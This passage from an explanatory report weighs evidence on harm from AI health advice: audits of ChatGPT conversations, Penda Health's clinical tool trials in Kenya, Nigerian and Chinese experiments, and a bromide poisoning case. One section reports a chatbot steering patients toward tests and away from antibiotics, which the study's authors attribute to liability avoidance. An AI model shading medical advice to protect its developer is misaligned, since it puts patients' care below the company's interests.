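A language model's score is also weaker evidence than a doctor's judgement. One of the two researchers checked a sample and named a specific fault, such as unsafe dosage advice, in all 128 conversations that Gemini had marked high-risk, but no independent clinician took part in the check. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat the scores as measures of risk, not of actual harm.

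They then had Gemini score the replies again, this time with a profile of the user built from earlier conversations. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Advice to fast, for instance, is usually harmless for a healthy adult but not for someone with an ulcer. Fitness conversations, first rated among the safest, were now rated among the riskiest. ChatGPT may not have had access to the earlier conversations when it answered, so the second score measures how well the advice suited the user more than how well ChatGPT used the information it had.

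The high-risk share rose with successive models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Each model answered different questions, so the rise doesn't establish that newer models were less safe. People may have had longer conversations with the newer models and asked them about more serious problems.

*What's Up, Doc?* (2025) examined 11,000 real health conversations from public collections for missing context and leading questions, but did not measure harm. Auditors who test ChatGPT with their own questions may get different answers through the API, which researchers often use, than they would on the website. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compared the two using 50 questions from patients.

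Surveys of chatbot use also miss people who read a model's advice without looking for it. Many search engines now provide AI-written summaries, and in a KFF survey, 68% of US adults said they had used a search engine for health information in the past year. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* reports failings in these summaries as well as in chatbots, but gives no error rate for them.

### Following errors through clinics in Kenya

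The most complete evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. In February 2024 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. When a clinician clicked a button, the tool sent the clinician's notes to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that Penda had not fine-tuned, and returned advice that patients never saw.

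In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had asked the tool for its fullest advice. The results give values for most of the terms in the formula.

| Step | Consultations |
|---|---|
| Reviewed | 1,469 |
| Advice contained a potentially harmful recommendation | 115 (7.8% of those reviewed) |
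| Final notes wholly or partly reflected that recommendation | 67 (58% of the 115) |
| Follow-up found that a patient had come to harm | 0 |

Finding no harm in 67 cases is compatible with a risk of up to about 4.5%, because the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly $3/n$ when $n$ cases produce no events. Across all 1,469 consultations, the upper end is about 0.2%. Clinicians used the tool in 36,670 consultations during those three months. If the sample was typical of them, the result is compatible with up to about 75 harmed patients, even if the follow-up missed nobody.

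The 58% figure probably overstates how often clinicians followed bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases, many proved to be judgement calls. Most involved an omission, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. In those cases, the clinician may have kept to an existing plan rather than followed the model's advice.

The clinicians' notes had safety concerns in 547 consultations (37%) before the model processed them. With the model's help, clinicians wholly or partly removed the risk in 118 of these. These corrections outnumbered the harmful recommendations that reached the final notes, but clinicians followed a much smaller share of the helpful advice (about 22%) than of the harmful advice.

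In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that checks notes automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red signal before they continue. The prompt for this version included a summary of clinical guidelines and details of Penda's setting.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the new version of the tool between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly chose which clinicians got it. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to reviewed a sample of 5,666 records. In the main period, from March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI paid for the study, employed several of its authors and selected the physician reviewers.

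The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits, or 5.5 per 100. If that was a 16% reduction, clinicians without the tool must have made a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits. The same calculation gives about 57% for treatment errors.

Yet among patients who answered a follow-up call eight days later, only 4.3% in the group without the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% in the group with it. That difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the errors reviewers counted evidently had no effect that patients could report by then, perhaps because many common illnesses clear up whatever the clinician prescribes. But about 60% of patients didn't answer the call, and some effects of a missed diagnosis take much longer to appear.

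*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that looked directly for harm and benefit. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. The tool ran on the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result favoured the tool, but neither difference was statistically significant.

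The trial's estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, which is good evidence against a large increase in short-term failures but little evidence about rare, serious harm. Reviewers linked none of the trial's 27 hospital admissions and six deaths to the tool, but detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. Physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

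Reviewing notes can make such a tool look better than it is. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. Health workers wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, then revised it after a language model commented on it. A physician saw every patient separately and decided the treatment, so the model's advice couldn't hurt anyone.

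Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. Health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. After seeing the model's comments, they ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for urinary infections and anaemia.

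The physicians had sometimes learned things from the patient that the health worker hadn't, so a model given only the health worker's notes could not have closed the whole gap. But the reviewers in Penda's first two studies also worked from written records, so part of the improvement that Korom and colleagues measured could be better documentation.

### Patients who consult a chatbot before their appointment

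Penda's tool advises clinicians, but most of the people in the surveys ask a chatbot themselves. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied patients' own use of a chatbot in a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. They randomly chose which patients could use a chatbot before seeing the doctor.

Access to the chatbot lowered the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it. If the offer made no difference to the others, the effect on those who did was

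$$\frac{4.6}{0.17} \approx 27 \text{ percentage points}$$

for prescriptions, and about 16 points for tests. So for these patients the chatbot's advice had a large effect on treatment, even though a doctor made the final decision.

The change was in the direction the chatbot advised. The chatbot attached cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' wish to avoid legal liability, and OpenAI's published guidelines list protecting the company from legal harm as one of their aims. The experiment didn't test that explanation. A model could also have learned caution about antibiotics from medical writing, which often warns against overuse.

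Chen and colleagues found no evidence of worse short-term outcomes. Patients with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but this result was marginally significant and may reflect changes in when people seek care rather than better health. Some patients may have avoided an unnecessary antibiotic, while others may have gone without a medicine they needed. The hospital's records don't distinguish between these cases, so the experiment measures the influence of the advice but not how often it was wrong.

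### A poisoning linked to ChatGPT

The best-known case of harm is a 60-year-old man who developed bromism, or chronic bromide poisoning. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk described him in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in August 2025. He had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he replaced the salt with sodium bromide bought online "after consultation with ChatGPT", according to the passage quoted in 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*.

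A 60-year-old man who had swapped his salt for sodium bromide after using ChatGPT arrived at an emergency department claiming that his neighbour was poisoning him, then developed hallucinations and tried to escape. Gulf News' *60-year-old follows ChatGPT salt diet tips, ends up hospitalised for 3 weeks* reports that he had no psychiatric history and that abnormal blood results led the doctors to suspect bromism. *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide* reports that his bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, compared with 0.9 to 7.3 in healthy people. He spent three weeks in hospital.

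The poisoning is well documented, but the doctors could not verify ChatGPT's part in it because they never saw the conversation, as BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* notes. They thought the patient had probably used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. Some news reports went further than the evidence. Gulf News states that the AI recommended sodium bromide, and Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises another newspaper for sensationalising the case.

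The missing conversation matters because different answers could have led to the same poisoning. ChatGPT might have given him the false and dangerous advice to eat sodium bromide. Or it might have said, correctly but without a warning, that bromide can replace chloride in cleaning, and he might have applied that to food. In that case, whether the model should have warned him depends on whether he had mentioned his diet.

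When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case in *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms of service. OpenAI also said its safety teams were working to reduce risks and to train its products to encourage people to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*.

### Why reported cases can't give a rate

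In January 2026 the patient safety organisation ECRI ranked the use of AI chatbots in medicine as the most significant health technology hazard of the year. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* lists some of the failures ECRI cited, including wrong diagnoses, invented body parts and advice to have unnecessary tests. The ranking is based on experts' concern about what could happen rather than a count of injured patients.

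Cases reach the medical literature only when patients happen to disclose that they used a chatbot. The man with bromism did not explain how he had come to take bromide until doctors had his psychosis under control. If he had never told them, they could have treated him just as well and recorded the poisoning without knowing of any link to AI. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice to stay at home and slowly gets worse is even less likely to appear in a report, because neither the patient nor the doctor may connect the delay in seeking care with the chatbot.

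Even where an incident reporting system exists, it can miss nearly all errors. At Penda, any member of staff can file a safety report, and staff filed 12 during Korom and colleagues' ten-week study. The reviewers' error rates imply that roughly 20,000 of the visits in that study involved a treatment error. Most of those errors probably did no noticeable harm, so staff had nothing to report, but an error rate estimated from the reports would be too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

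Seven of the 12 reports came from clinicians who had the tool. In three of these cases, it had issued warnings that might have prevented or reduced the harm. In one of the three, an infant with low oxygen levels died. The tool had recommended oxygen, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alert. In three other cases, the tool failed to suggest a safer course, missing a wrong diagnosis of a child's stomach ulcer, a drug unsuitable for early pregnancy and a positive test for a stomach infection.

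Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool never actively caused harm. That is fair, since it changed nothing in those three visits, but counting only active harm leaves out every omission. A patient at home who relies only on a chatbot has no clinician to supply a warning it omits.

Published cases also can't show how common these errors are, because they don't include a count of the users among whom they occurred. With 230 million people asking ChatGPT about health each week, a weekly risk of one serious poisoning per ten million users would cause 23 poisonings a week. A few published cases would be consistent with that risk or a much smaller one. None of the studies described here used inquests or lawsuits, though a court can sometimes obtain the conversation that doctors couldn't.

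A rate would still need a comparison. The harm a chatbot adds is the harm among its users minus the harm the same people would have suffered without it:

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{chatbot}} - H_{\text{alternative}}$$

Without a chatbot, people might search the web, ask a relative or get no advice at all. The man who ate sodium bromide was already looking for a way to avoid chloride and might have found one on a website. In the Oxford experiment, people with a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as people using their ordinary methods. Only the randomised studies in Kenya and China made this kind of comparison with real patients, and neither found a significant increase in short-term harm.

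### Benefits by the same standard

Stories of benefit have similar weaknesses. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a Kenyan clinician named Njeri, who referred a child with a possible heart defect to a specialist after a prompt from AI Consult. The specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Njeri says she would have missed it "on any other day". This account is stronger than the bromide case in one respect, because the tool's advice is part of the clinic's workflow and a specialist checked the result. But it also depends on one person's belief about what would otherwise have happened.

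Users' satisfaction with AI health answers is poor evidence that the answers helped them. Among people who had used AI for physical health, 92% told KFF they were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, and 95% of the chatbot users in the Pew Research Center survey found the information at least somewhat helpful. People who received false reassurance might well say the same until their illness got worse. Similarly, Penda's patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere after a clinician had given them an inappropriate medicine (7.9%) than after appropriate treatment (12.3%).

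Penda's comparisons of clinicians with and without the tool provide better evidence of benefit. In the 2025 trial, reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool, and patients' antibiotics cost slightly less. These are improvements in the process of care, but the trial found no significant improvement in patients' health, so benefit to patients is also unproven by the standard applied to harm.

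### Whether missing training caused the harm

None of these sources can show that an injury happened because a model lacked condition-specific training. No case or study has all four things needed to show this: the conversation, the exact model, evidence that the answer caused the injury, and a test showing that a copy of the model trained on the condition would have answered better.

Some of the errors at Penda seem to come from gaps in training data. In the 2024 audit, GPT-4o read "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which Agweyu and colleagues considered a misreading given Nairobi's altitude. They expect adapting the model to Kenya would have improved its advice, but that would mean training it on local conditions and note-writing rather than on a particular disease. Reviewers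 found invented or inaccurate content in only 3.4% of consultations, and the most common harmful recommendation was an unsuitable medicine.

Penda's later version supplied much of the missing local information through the prompt. Korom and colleagues suggest that adapting a capable model to a clinic may not require fine-tuning, but they didn't compare fine-tuning with prompting. The drop from 7.8% potentially harmful advice in the audit to 4.2% unsafe red alerts in the trial doesn't show that the prompt worked, because reviewers examined different kinds of output.

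According to *Challenges of Auditing*, OpenAI reports that the models behind ChatGPT's health conversations receive dedicated health training and that physicians help to evaluate them. Errors by recent versions therefore can't be attributed to a complete lack of medical training, although nothing suggests that the training covers each disease in depth.

Doctors in the early twentieth century linked bromism to nearly 10% of psychiatric admissions, so medical writing had described it long before ChatGPT existed. A researcher who had the man's conversation from the bromide case could ask the same version of the model directly whether sodium bromide is safe to eat. If the answer was no, the model already had the fact it needed, and training it on bromism would have been the wrong fix.
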